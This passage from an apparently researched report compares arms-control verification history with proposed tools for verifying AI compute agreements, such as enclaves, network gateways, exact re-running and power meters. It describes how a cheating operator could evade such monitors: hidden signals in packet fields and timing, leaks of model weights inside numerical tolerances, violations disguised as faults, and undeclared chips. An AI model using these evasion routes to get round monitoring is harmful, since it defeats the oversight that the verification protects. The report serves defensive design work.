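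The Soviet change of mind about inspections, which Coe and Vaynman also describe, extended to cases that needed no new instrument. In 1986 Moscow accepted short-notice inspections of military exercises in Europe, which relied on ordinary observers. It also let American scientists from a private environmental group place seismometers near Semipalatinsk. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, explain that Soviet leaders had earlier feared both Western armies and the effect of openness on their own citizens' faith in the system. A scanner can't explain such a broad change, so Moscow probably accepted inspections mainly because its policy had shifted.

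New measurements helped more with an older agreement, the 1974 treaty in which the superpowers limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it at first, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Egel and Vaynman write that such joint experiments let both sides draw new conclusions about what their instruments could do. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990 with new verification rules. The political thaw and the technical work both look important, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

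The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Russia later deployed a missile that the treaty banned, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. To count the warheads on a missile, an inspector has to look at the top of it, where their shape and arrangement may be secret. The host therefore covered the objects on the missile, and the inspector counted the covered shapes. If the host said that one of the objects wasn't a nuclear warhead, the inspector could check with a radiation detector. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and together they completed more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020.

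Russia refused to resume New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, a year after it invaded Ukraine. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. His complaint is a version of the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has some logic even if one rejects his account of the war, because information about which bombers are at which base is more dangerous in wartime. But the inspection rules hadn't changed since 2011, and Russia said it would keep respecting the treaty's numerical limits.

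The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Perkovich, writing before then, blamed domestic politics more than monitoring for the decline of nuclear arms control. He argues that leaders avoid negotiated limits when they expect compromise with an adversary to do them more political harm than good at home, and that polarisation in the United States has made that harm severe. He also thinks balanced limits are harder to design among several competing nuclear powers than between two. A better cover for warheads would not make either problem easier.

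### Warheads that inspectors may not see

New START counted warheads on missiles but did not require either side to destroy any warheads. A treaty on dismantling them would be harder to verify, because the host would have to convince an inspector that an object is a real warhead and not a decoy, without revealing its design. Work on this problem is the closest precedent for confidentiality tools in AI.

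Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied how the agency could monitor material removed from the two countries' weapons programmes. The central device in this project, called the Trilateral Initiative, was an information barrier, which stands between a radiation detector and the inspector. The detector takes a full, classified measurement, and a computer compares it with agreed criteria, such as whether the object holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light. American laboratories showed Russian experts a working version in 2000, using a classified weapon component, and a Russian laboratory demonstrated its own in 2009.

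Neither party could fully trust an inspection device that the other had built. The host had to worry that it would record secrets, and the inspector had to worry that it would give a passing result whatever it measured. Each wanted to examine the device closely, preferably after the other side had, before it was used on a real warhead.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed in *Nature* a way to check that a warhead is genuine without measuring its secret design. The method needs a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons passing through a warhead leave a pattern of counts on the detectors behind it, and that pattern would reveal its design. Before the test, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the reverse of the pattern. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, so the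 inspector sees a flat image, while a different object leaves a visible mismatch.

The host could cheat by preloading detectors to match a fake, so the inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors go behind the reference and which go behind the object under test. A host that has prepared a special set for the fake has an even chance of being caught in each round, and is very unlikely to escape detection if the test is repeated. In 2016 some of the same researchers demonstrated the comparison in a laboratory, using metal cubes in place of warheads.

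No arms treaty uses an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test of this kind. Diplomatic documents suggest that there was no treaty in which to use them. In a joint statement at Helsinki in March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their next strategic treaty, START III, should include openness about warhead stocks and the destruction of warheads. They planned to begin negotiations once the previous treaty, START II, was in force. The Russian parliament approved START II only in 2000, with conditions tied to the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in June 2002, and a day later Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

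The Trilateral Initiative ended in September 2002. Its members had drafted a model agreement, but neither the United States nor Russia placed any weapons material under it. When the zero-knowledge proposal appeared in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, nobody was negotiating limits that needed it.

The tools may matter more than these events suggest. Governments may have avoided warhead limits for decades because they expected any check to expose their designs. The Helsinki statement counts against the view that secrecy kept the subject off the agenda, because the two presidents accepted the goal before either side had a device it trusted. But tested equipment might still have made START III easier to defend to sceptical generals.

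### Chemical weapons and managed access

A factory that makes pesticides can have much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents, so a ban on chemical weapons has to cover private plants whose processes are trade secrets. In this respect, AI companies are more like the chemical industry than like missile forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, handled the problem of trade secrets almost entirely through procedure.

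The most intrusive check is the challenge inspection. Any member may request one at any site on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. But the host may protect unrelated secrets under rules known as managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances or their traces are present. It can also let inspectors see only a random sample of rooms, which they choose. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. An annex on confidentiality sets rules for how the inspecting organisation stores company information and how it punishes staff who leak it.

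These rules made the convention easier to accept. The United States had proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984, then backed away as its agencies considered letting foreign inspectors into secret American sites. Managed access allowed it to keep the principle of intrusive inspection and protect those sites. American chemical companies helped work out the procedures and later urged the Senate to approve the treaty. But the politics were changing too. The Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal in August 1987, before the negotiators had settled the details, and the Gulf War of 1991 made the subject of chemical weapons more urgent.

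The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best case for the view that secrecy can block a treaty that states otherwise want. But covers over sensitive equipment, sampling rules and penalties removed that obstacle without new technology. Managed access has not had a hard test. International inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to industrial plants, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. American law allows the president to refuse one on national-security grounds.

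The method would transfer only partly to AI. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips and check cables while the host covered screens and closed off unrelated rooms. But if the host logged off its computers, it would hide the activity the inspectors came to check. Verifying what the chips computed would require a technical method that doesn't rely on direct observation.

### The failed biological weapons protocol

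The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no verification system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The protocol would have required declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to them, and investigations of suspected breaches, with managed access allowing host countries to limit what inspectors saw. On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with further changes. The talks ended within weeks.

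Mahley said that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and could harm defences against biological attack. He also feared it would weaken export controls, and argued that it would do little to deter or expose cheaters. Daley attributes the protocol's failure to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls, although he thinks the nature of biotechnology made the politics harder.

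Commercial secrecy was probably not decisive. The American drug industry did object to visits, and a competitor can gain more from a single microbial strain than from seeing a chemical plant. But Britain and Germany also had large drug companies to protect, and their governments were prepared to accept a protocol, so something else must explain most of the difference between their position and Washington's.

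The biodefence objection was stronger. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet-style germ bomb and planned to produce a more dangerous strain of anthrax, both as defensive research. A declaration would have drawn attention to such programmes. Managed access can protect the details of a laboratory's work, but it does little to hide the fact that the work exists.

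The dispute over export controls was about trade. Iran and several other developing countries wanted to weaken the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western states that restricts sales of sensitive biological and chemical goods. Its members refused, and no inspection technology could have settled the disagreement.

Mahley also had doubts about detection that did not depend on secrecy. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of an agent from a tiny sample and quickly destroy the evidence, so even a host that hid nothing might not reassure inspectors. This made the risks of openness harder to justify.

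In 2001 the United States refused to accept even an amended version of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol, which suggests that protecting secrets better would not have saved it. That December it also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The problem predated the Bush administration, as agencies under President Clinton had already resisted routine visits. Other governments with objections could let the United States do the refusing, so nobody knows how many would have signed.

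### The cases compared

| Case | Was secrecy an obstacle? | Did a tool or procedure remove it? | Did an agreement follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on underground tests, 1958–63 | Yes, Soviet leaders feared spying | No; research narrowed the gap over inspections | Only a limited treaty that allowed underground tests |
| Ban on underground tests, late 1960s to today | Less and less | Largely, through seismology and voting rules for inspections | A treaty in 1996, still not in force |
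| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, until Soviet policy changed | Partly; the scanner arrived after the signing | Yes, until 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Yes, over warhead design | Yes, with covers and counting rules | Yes; Russia suspended participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Warhead dismantlement, from 1996 | Yes | Partly, in demonstrations | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes, for companies and armed forces | Largely, through managed access | Yes, in force since 1997 |
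| Biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001 | Yes, most clearly for biodefence | No; managed access left it unsolved | No |

Methods of protecting secrets succeeded most clearly in New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, where governments already wanted a deal and the methods were mostly procedural. The underground test ban and the warhead work show that greatly reducing the secrecy problem may not produce a binding treaty. None of these cases shows that an instrument alone was enough to bring unwilling governments to an agreement.

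Six efforts are too few for a statistical conclusion, and the Soviet Union or Russia was a central party to most of them. The sample may also understate the importance of secrecy. If secrecy often stops governments from opening talks, as Coe and Vaynman's theory implies, the cases where it was the greatest obstacle never become famous negotiations and don't appear in the table.

The causes are open to dispute too. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that historians have few Soviet documents. It also argues that policymakers commonly use one agreement to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at once, so a treaty may have no single cause. Some of the historians had interests of their own, including Richards, a seismologist who had long worked on monitoring with American defence funding.

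Some differences between AI and these weapons strengthen the case that privacy-preserving technology is the binding constraint, and others weaken it. Private companies own most of the relevant machines, so the chemical industry is a better guide than missile bases. Negotiators could count missiles and expect the count to mean the same ten years later, but better algorithms can change what a given amount of computation produces. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements also rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. An AI race may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

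## How far confidentiality tools for AI verification work today

American scientists had a working information barrier for warheads by 2000, but no treaty has used one. AI verification is at an earlier stage. Researchers have published detailed designs and tested some of the parts, but no two rival governments have run a complete check on each other.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China agree that companies may run only AI models that have passed certain safety tests, and China wants to check an American data centre. Under the scheme from Harack and colleagues outlined earlier, China receives commitments to the code, the data and the model's weights while the data centre does its ordinary work.

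Re-checking everything would mean repeating all of the data centre's work, so a practical system needs random samples. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows a single customer request through such a system. A device on the network cable commits to all incoming and outgoing traffic, without knowing which bytes belong to which request. The American operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest listing what each stretch of it was. China can pick commitments at random at any later date, and the operator must then produce the matching data and the settings needed to repeat the computation.

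Harack and colleagues would take this data to a mutually verified data centre on neutral ground. Cankaya would instead put an isolated set of computers inside the American data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Each government would supply a computer it trusts. Both computers would check that the data matches the commitments, that re-running the work gives the recorded output, and that the model was on the approved list, and would release a verdict only if their results match.

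A small random sample of records can be enough to catch cheating. If a cheater misreports a fraction p of its records, the probability that k random checks catch at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a cheater who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. But if only one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks find one about 0.3% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about three million checks. Sampling therefore suits rules that a state can break only by doing a lot of computation, and would do little to stop someone from asking a model a single dangerous question.

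A failed check may not mean that anyone cheated. An operator that can't produce the data behind a commitment has failed outright, but a different answer on a re-run could result from a false declaration, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. In the system overview, Cankaya warns that a cheater could pass off a violation as a malfunction, while a Verifier that treated every bug as a breach would soon destroy the agreement. He leaves the procedure for investigating such cases to negotiation. Even a withheld verdict leaks a little information, because a malicious computer could disagree on purpose to send a signal. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

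A rival can also learn more from several verdicts than from any one of them, and can combine these routine reports with satellite images and hiring data. Daley therefore wants any treaty system tested against repeated questions and combined data sources, a harder standard than the six narrow tasks in the leakage research he cites.

### Two ways to make the commitments

The scheme depends on honest commitments. If they come from the confidential-computing features of the AI chips, the Verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chips. If they come from new devices on the data centre's cables, the Verifier has to be sure that the data centre has no other way to communicate. Harack and colleagues suggest running both systems in parallel, since each requires trust in different things.

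The two approaches also have different timetables. Chips with confidential computing are already on sale, but adding new verification features to future chips could require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. The new chips would then take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Network devices, by contrast, can use older and simpler chips, which rivals could inspect or even manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think engineers could have such devices working in as little as several months of focused effort, but they say the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale are unknown.

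A third proposal combines features of both. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a secure processor that would monitor what goes into and out of an AI chip. It would apply the agreed rules on the spot, without reporting the chip's work to anyone, and could block a forbidden computation before it finished. The parties could update the rules together as AI changed. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But the processor would need an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it, and that enclosure would have to work against a government with its own hardware laboratories.

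Baker and colleagues place these ideas in a larger system with six layers. One layer uses features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use, which analysts could compare with the declared workload. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify compliance without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

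Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 expert interviews to outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But they expect cheaters to be able to get around the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress. The open problems they list include showing from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and detecting code or data designed to fool a partial re-run. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and its proposed answers are much weaker evidence than a device that has withstood an attack.

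### Enclaves between companies and between states

Confidential computing has the best record of practical tests. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute mentioned earlier. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, the institute hosted a set of biology questions, and the test ran in enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips in a commercial cloud. OpenMined believes it was the first practical test of these enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. The trial was small and showed that more security work was needed.

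Later projects have moved closer to real products. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside an enclave and lets users confirm that the model they are talking to passed. Without such a check, a state bound by a treaty could submit one model for testing and deploy another. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a double-blind test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and other partners. The developer could not see the questions, so it could not train later models on them.

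The participants in these trials all wanted the test to work, but between hostile states, the Prover owns the building and has unlimited time alone with the machines. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on enclaves, and vendors exclude such attacks from their security guarantees. A company that broke into a partner's enclave would risk lawsuits and the loss of its customers, and many companies lack the equipment to try, whereas a government has specialist laboratories and little to fear from a court. It can also buy the same chips and practise in secret until an attack is reliable, as Cankaya notes in the system overview.

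Another problem is that an enclave's report of what it ran is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker, and the leading supplier, Nvidia, is American. China would have to believe that Nvidia could refuse a secret request from Washington. Cankaya doubts that governments will trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own. He points out that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. He recommends that each side use its own chips to check the other's, instead of continuing to look for a chip that both trust.

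In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the same institute, Gloria Z (2026) thinks enclaves could replace human trust in monitoring AI, but finds it unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable. That probably depends on what secret the enclave would hold. A government might store test questions in a rival's enclave because it can replace them next year, but refuse to store the weights of its best military model there.

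Speed is a lesser concern. Enclaves slow a computation mainly by encrypting data entering and leaving the chip, so the slowdown depends on the workload. The trials above tested models only briefly and are poor evidence of the slowdown over months of training on thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that owners may need to replace chips that lack adequate security features, which could cost far more than the slowdown.

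### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway device on every link between a data centre and the outside world, because computation inside a data centre is of little use to its owner if the results can't get out. The device would compute commitments to all the traffic and send only these to the Verifier, who could later demand that a sample of the traffic be checked.

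A dishonest operator might hide messages in the traffic. Each packet carries technical labels, some of which can take almost any value, and the timing of packets can also encode information. The gateway therefore overwrites the adjustable labels with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If either side alone chose the random numbers, it could use them to send a hidden message, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

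The Prover also worries that the Verifier's equipment will send out more than commitments. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre therefore gives the Prover an identical copy of the signal, and the Prover recomputes the commitments and checks that they match the copy. Splitters elsewhere in the device let the Verifier check the Prover's equipment in the same way. Each side needs to trust only its own processors and some simple optical parts, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

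Cankaya and colleagues aim to cover data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. Nobody has tested the complete design. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built traffic-cleaning devices that run at that speed, so closing the gap is probably a matter of engineering effort.

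The more serious weakness is in the AI's answers. AI chips round their calculations, and the same question can produce slightly different numbers depending on how the software arranges the work. A Verifier that re-runs a computation may therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater can hide information within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the cheater controls every answer. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day.

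The gateway can't stop a hidden computation whose useful result is very short, such as a yes or no. It also gives no protection if the building has a secret radio transmitter or an extra cable. Cankaya and colleagues leave these risks to physical monitoring and other checks on what the chips are doing.

Two pilots are testing parts of this approach on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post by a hardware engineering firm, describes the firm's work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, where it is combining network taps with a method for checking re-run answers despite small numerical differences. The post also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan for racks of H100 chips and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo presents both projects as work in progress and reports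 no results. The Lucid testbed may be more informative than another cooperative demonstration, because its attackers are trying to make the mechanisms fail.

### Re-running the work exactly

The leak in the answers would mostly disappear if a Verifier could reproduce them exactly. In the bit-exact paper, Cankaya tested whether the apparent randomness of AI chips is real by running the same models on the same inputs with standard, unmodified software. The outputs matched to the last bit when he kept the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work among chips, and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together) the same. The exceptions were some models in compressed number formats, where the software added up partial results in an unpredictable order.

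He then wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model with two main kinds of component. For one kind, the program matched every value he checked on four types of Nvidia chip. For the other, it matched all 71 million values he compared. A Verifier could therefore check work from a rival's chips without owning any of them, which would help a country that export controls cut off from the newest hardware.

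The Prover would need to record only a little extra information, mainly the batch size at each step. The rounding errors could also help catch cheating. If an operator slips unreported work into a batch, the rounding of the declared answers usually changes, and the re-run exposes it. Software that gives the same answer at every batch size would remove this clue. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek runs such software on a frontier model and claims that it slows the model very little.

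Checking takes little computing power because the sample is small. For a service that handles two trillion tokens a day, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day would take about three high-end server processors, and checking a larger sample of much longer sequences would take about 275. He thinks both figures should be at least ten times higher to allow for the computation needed to imitate another chip.

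Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, which means running a finished model. Training involves further calculations, some of which can add numbers in an unpredictable order, and he hasn't shown that a Verifier can reproduce them. He reports that frontier developers already prefer alternatives to the unpredictable calculations, but the gap matters because many proposed agreements concern training. The emulator also covers only Nvidia chips and an older style of model. Most frontier models send each token through only some of their parts. Cankaya has inspected the code of one such model and expects the method to extend to them.

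Cankaya wrote or co-wrote three of the works behind this part of the case. The bit-exact paper is a preprint, but its code is public, so others can check the result. Until they do, the strongest engineering evidence that re-running takes little compute depends heavily on one researcher.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared facility, because the Prover would generate it on its own machines and the Verifier would check it without any secret data passing through shared equipment. In the system overview, Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback to adopt if they mature. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, without giving a figure, that zero-knowledge proofs still required a great deal of computation for AI. They expected only narrow uses without an important breakthrough.

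Proving only a sample of the computation makes a higher overhead tolerable. The 3,200 sequences in Cankaya's example take about one hundred-thousandth of the service's daily computation. If proving a computation takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it, proving this sample would add about 1% to the service's workload. At 100,000 times, the proofs would need as much computing as the service itself. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Sampling would not reduce the overhead if a treaty required proof of an entire training run.

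One limit would remain even if proofs took less computation. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that when checks depend on something outside the computation, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory experiment, no method can check every claim of this kind without revealing the secret behind it, even if both sides have much more computing time than the original task took.

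One example is a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes a set of laboratory tests. In a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, the company is claiming that some row contains only passes. A fraud could pick a row at random and behave as if it were full of passes. A Verifier can expose the fraud only by looking up the real results in that row, which reveals the molecule. Any method that reliably catches frauds therefore also reveals an honest company's secret. The proof assumes that the test results are random, so it rules out a general method but not methods for particular problems.

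Whether the result affects an AI agreement depends on the rule being verified. A claim that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations is pure arithmetic, so the result doesn't apply. A claim that a secret model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons may depend on an expert who reads its answers, in which case the result may apply. Chiesa and colleagues get around this by having the expert or laboratory digitally sign each judgement. The Prover then proves that it holds the right signed judgements without revealing them. But the signer sees the secrets and has to be honest, so two rival governments would need to find an expert whom both trusted.

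### Ratings

These ratings assume the opponent is a hostile state that owns the building and can study copies of the equipment in its own laboratories. "Near" means the main parts exist and a few years of engineering could plausibly finish the tool.

| Tool | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitments | Usable now | The mathematics is mature, but dishonest hardware can commit to false records |
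| Enclaves on existing AI chips | Usable now between companies, unproven against a state | Cooperative tests have worked; vendors don't guarantee protection from physical attack |
| Network fingerprinting | Near | Engineers have built the main parts separately, but nobody has tested the whole device |
| Exact re-running of inference | Near | It works on a small model and Nvidia chips |
| Exact re-running of training | Unproven | Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order |
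| Power and other sensors | Unproven | Analysts can't yet reliably infer the workload from the measurements |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Unproven | They need enclosures that can resist a state |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Usable now for narrow claims, unproven for frontier models | Cost, and the limit on claims that need outside judgement |
| Mutually verified data centre | Unproven | Researchers are still asking for a roadmap to build one |

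### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can replace missing technology "given sufficient political will from the relevant actors". How well it does so also depends on what the Verifier wants to know.

Verification works best for locating chips, because inspectors could start counting them now. Alternatively, a chip could prove its own location by answering signals from servers around the world, which would time its replies. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Inspectors are available sooner and are harder to fool, but they see the inside of the building, while the chip might reveal only its approximate location.

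For a ban on large training runs, Scher and Thiergart consider the data cap described earlier especially promising. In their example, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger updates that training requires. Engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need to check only the cables.

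But the data cap is best suited to agreements that forbid large training runs or confine them to licensed sites. If an agreement allows large runs under certain conditions, the permitted clusters need their fast connections, and the Verifier has to find out what they are computing. Inspectors must then either read the code and logs or use a tool that analyzes them confidentially. Better methods of training across distant sites would also weaken the cap.

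Access is a poor substitute for confidentiality tools when both sides have secrets. Suppose China wants to test an American model with questions that the Americans must not see. Running the test on American machines would let the Americans read the questions, while running it on Chinese machines would give the Chinese government the model's weights. Adding inspectors doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to hold both secrets. Enclaves and mutually verified data centres are designed for this problem. A neutral third party could also hold both secrets, but only if both governments trusted it.

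Scher and Thiergart show that missing technology need not prevent an agreement on chip counts or a training ban between governments willing to open their data centres. They assume substantial political will, so their argument can't show that governments will be willing. Less willing governments might accept a device on a cable but refuse an inspector who reads code. Better tools would reduce the political will these governments need for an agreement.

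The tools also depend on physical access to data centres. Cankaya's system overview calls for continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals. Inspectors would take randomly chosen optical parts away for laboratory examination. A government that chose the most advanced tools would still have a rival's sensors, and perhaps guards, on its premises, though the guards would have no reason to look at its code.

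## Verification problems that confidentiality tools do not solve

If every tool rated in the previous section worked perfectly, the United States could prove to China that a declared training run obeyed the rules without revealing anything else about it. China would still know nothing about undeclared runs, because these tools check only the computing that someone submits to them. Even for declared runs, the agreed limit might be out of date, the safety test might miss a dangerous ability, or the proof of a violation might arrive too late to matter.

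### Undeclared chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, splits the enforcement of a limit on AI computing into three jobs. Inspectors have to stop monitored chips from breaking the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find the existing chips that are outside it. Confidentiality tools help mainly with the first job, which also gets the most attention in the eight proposals the paper compares. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding unmonitored chips to become impossible before the other two jobs do.

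New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a small number of plants could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If they did this well, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

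That first search would be hard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public sources, covers sites with only 15% of the chips. If each chip counts as one Nvidia H100, a cluster of 100,000 is about 0.5% of the world's stock, so a register that was 99% complete could still miss two such clusters.

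Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary commercial buildings, and the single public study behind this estimate missed every site below that size in its sample. Baker and colleagues suggest also using suppliers' records of other specialised equipment and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public estimates.

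How much this matters depends on the limit that states choose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would forbid groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. That limit is 600 times below the size satellites can reliably detect, so enforcing it would depend on chip records, informants and inspections.

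Undeclared chips alone could prevent a strict ban. In the numerical example in the section on arms-control theory, a rival that could keep the probability of detection low gained from cheating however well the tools protected secrets. Undeclared chips are a weaker objection to an agreement to declare the largest training runs, because those runs need many more chips. States have also tolerated imperfect detection before. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, notes that Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded nuclear inspectors for a time, and the inspection system survived.

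### Extra work on declared chips

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know whether the owner is using them for more than it has declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests how much inspectors can learn about this from a power meter. Baker is also the lead author of the six-layer scheme, which includes such meters, so the paper partly tests his own proposal.

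A meter on the power supply is attractive because its reading doesn't pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. In the study's setup, the Verifier trusts the meter, accepts that the declared work really ran, and asks how much additional computation the measured energy would allow. But on an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold across the conditions tested, and twofold even within a single number format, so one energy total is consistent with very different amounts of computation.

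Kimpson and colleagues write β for the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading can't exclude. The unit is the machine's capacity, meaning what it could do over the same period if it ran only the declared type of work. If the declared work takes up a share h of that capacity, then

β(h) = min[sh + b, γ(1 − h)]

The first expression is the energy limit, where s measures the uncertainty about the energy the declared work needs, and b the uncertainty about the power the machine uses for everything else. The second expression is the time limit, set by the time left on the machine, where γ is how much faster other types of operation can run than the declared type. The A100 measurements imply that s is about 2.1 and b about 0.26, while Nvidia's published speeds give a γ of 2. As h rises, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. They meet at h = 0.42, where β reaches its worst-case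 value of 1.16.

The meter alone can't exclude hidden work amounting to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some operations run faster than the declared type. An operator may not be able to hide that much, because the calculation sets each uncertainty to its worst value and a real schedule might not reach them all at once. In a laboratory comparison, two runs used the same energy although one did extra work worth 41% of capacity. For this chip, the true worst case is therefore between 41% and 116%, and even the lower figure would leave a large gap in a treaty.

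Additional information narrows the bound. If the Verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware, β falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 if the hidden work also resembles one of two AI workloads the researchers measured and the chip's background power is that of a machine already in use. But both figures hold only if the Verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to observe. If the Verifier doesn't know it, β stays at about 1 even after a re-run.

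The study covers one chip model from one vendor on one cluster, and it offers no bound for a whole data centre. Its energy readings came from the chip's counter, whereas an inspector's meter would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which would widen the bound. The researchers could not control the clock speed, so they may have seen less variation than a determined operator could produce. They assumed a value for the difference between the Verifier's and the Prover's hardware. Some of their lowest-energy operations computed nothing useful.

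Power readings are therefore much too weak to be an independent layer of verification for now. This need not block an agreement, because network devices and re-runs check the same thing. Confidentiality tools would help with re-runs, since a state is more likely to permit one if its code and data stay secret.

### Training spread over many sites

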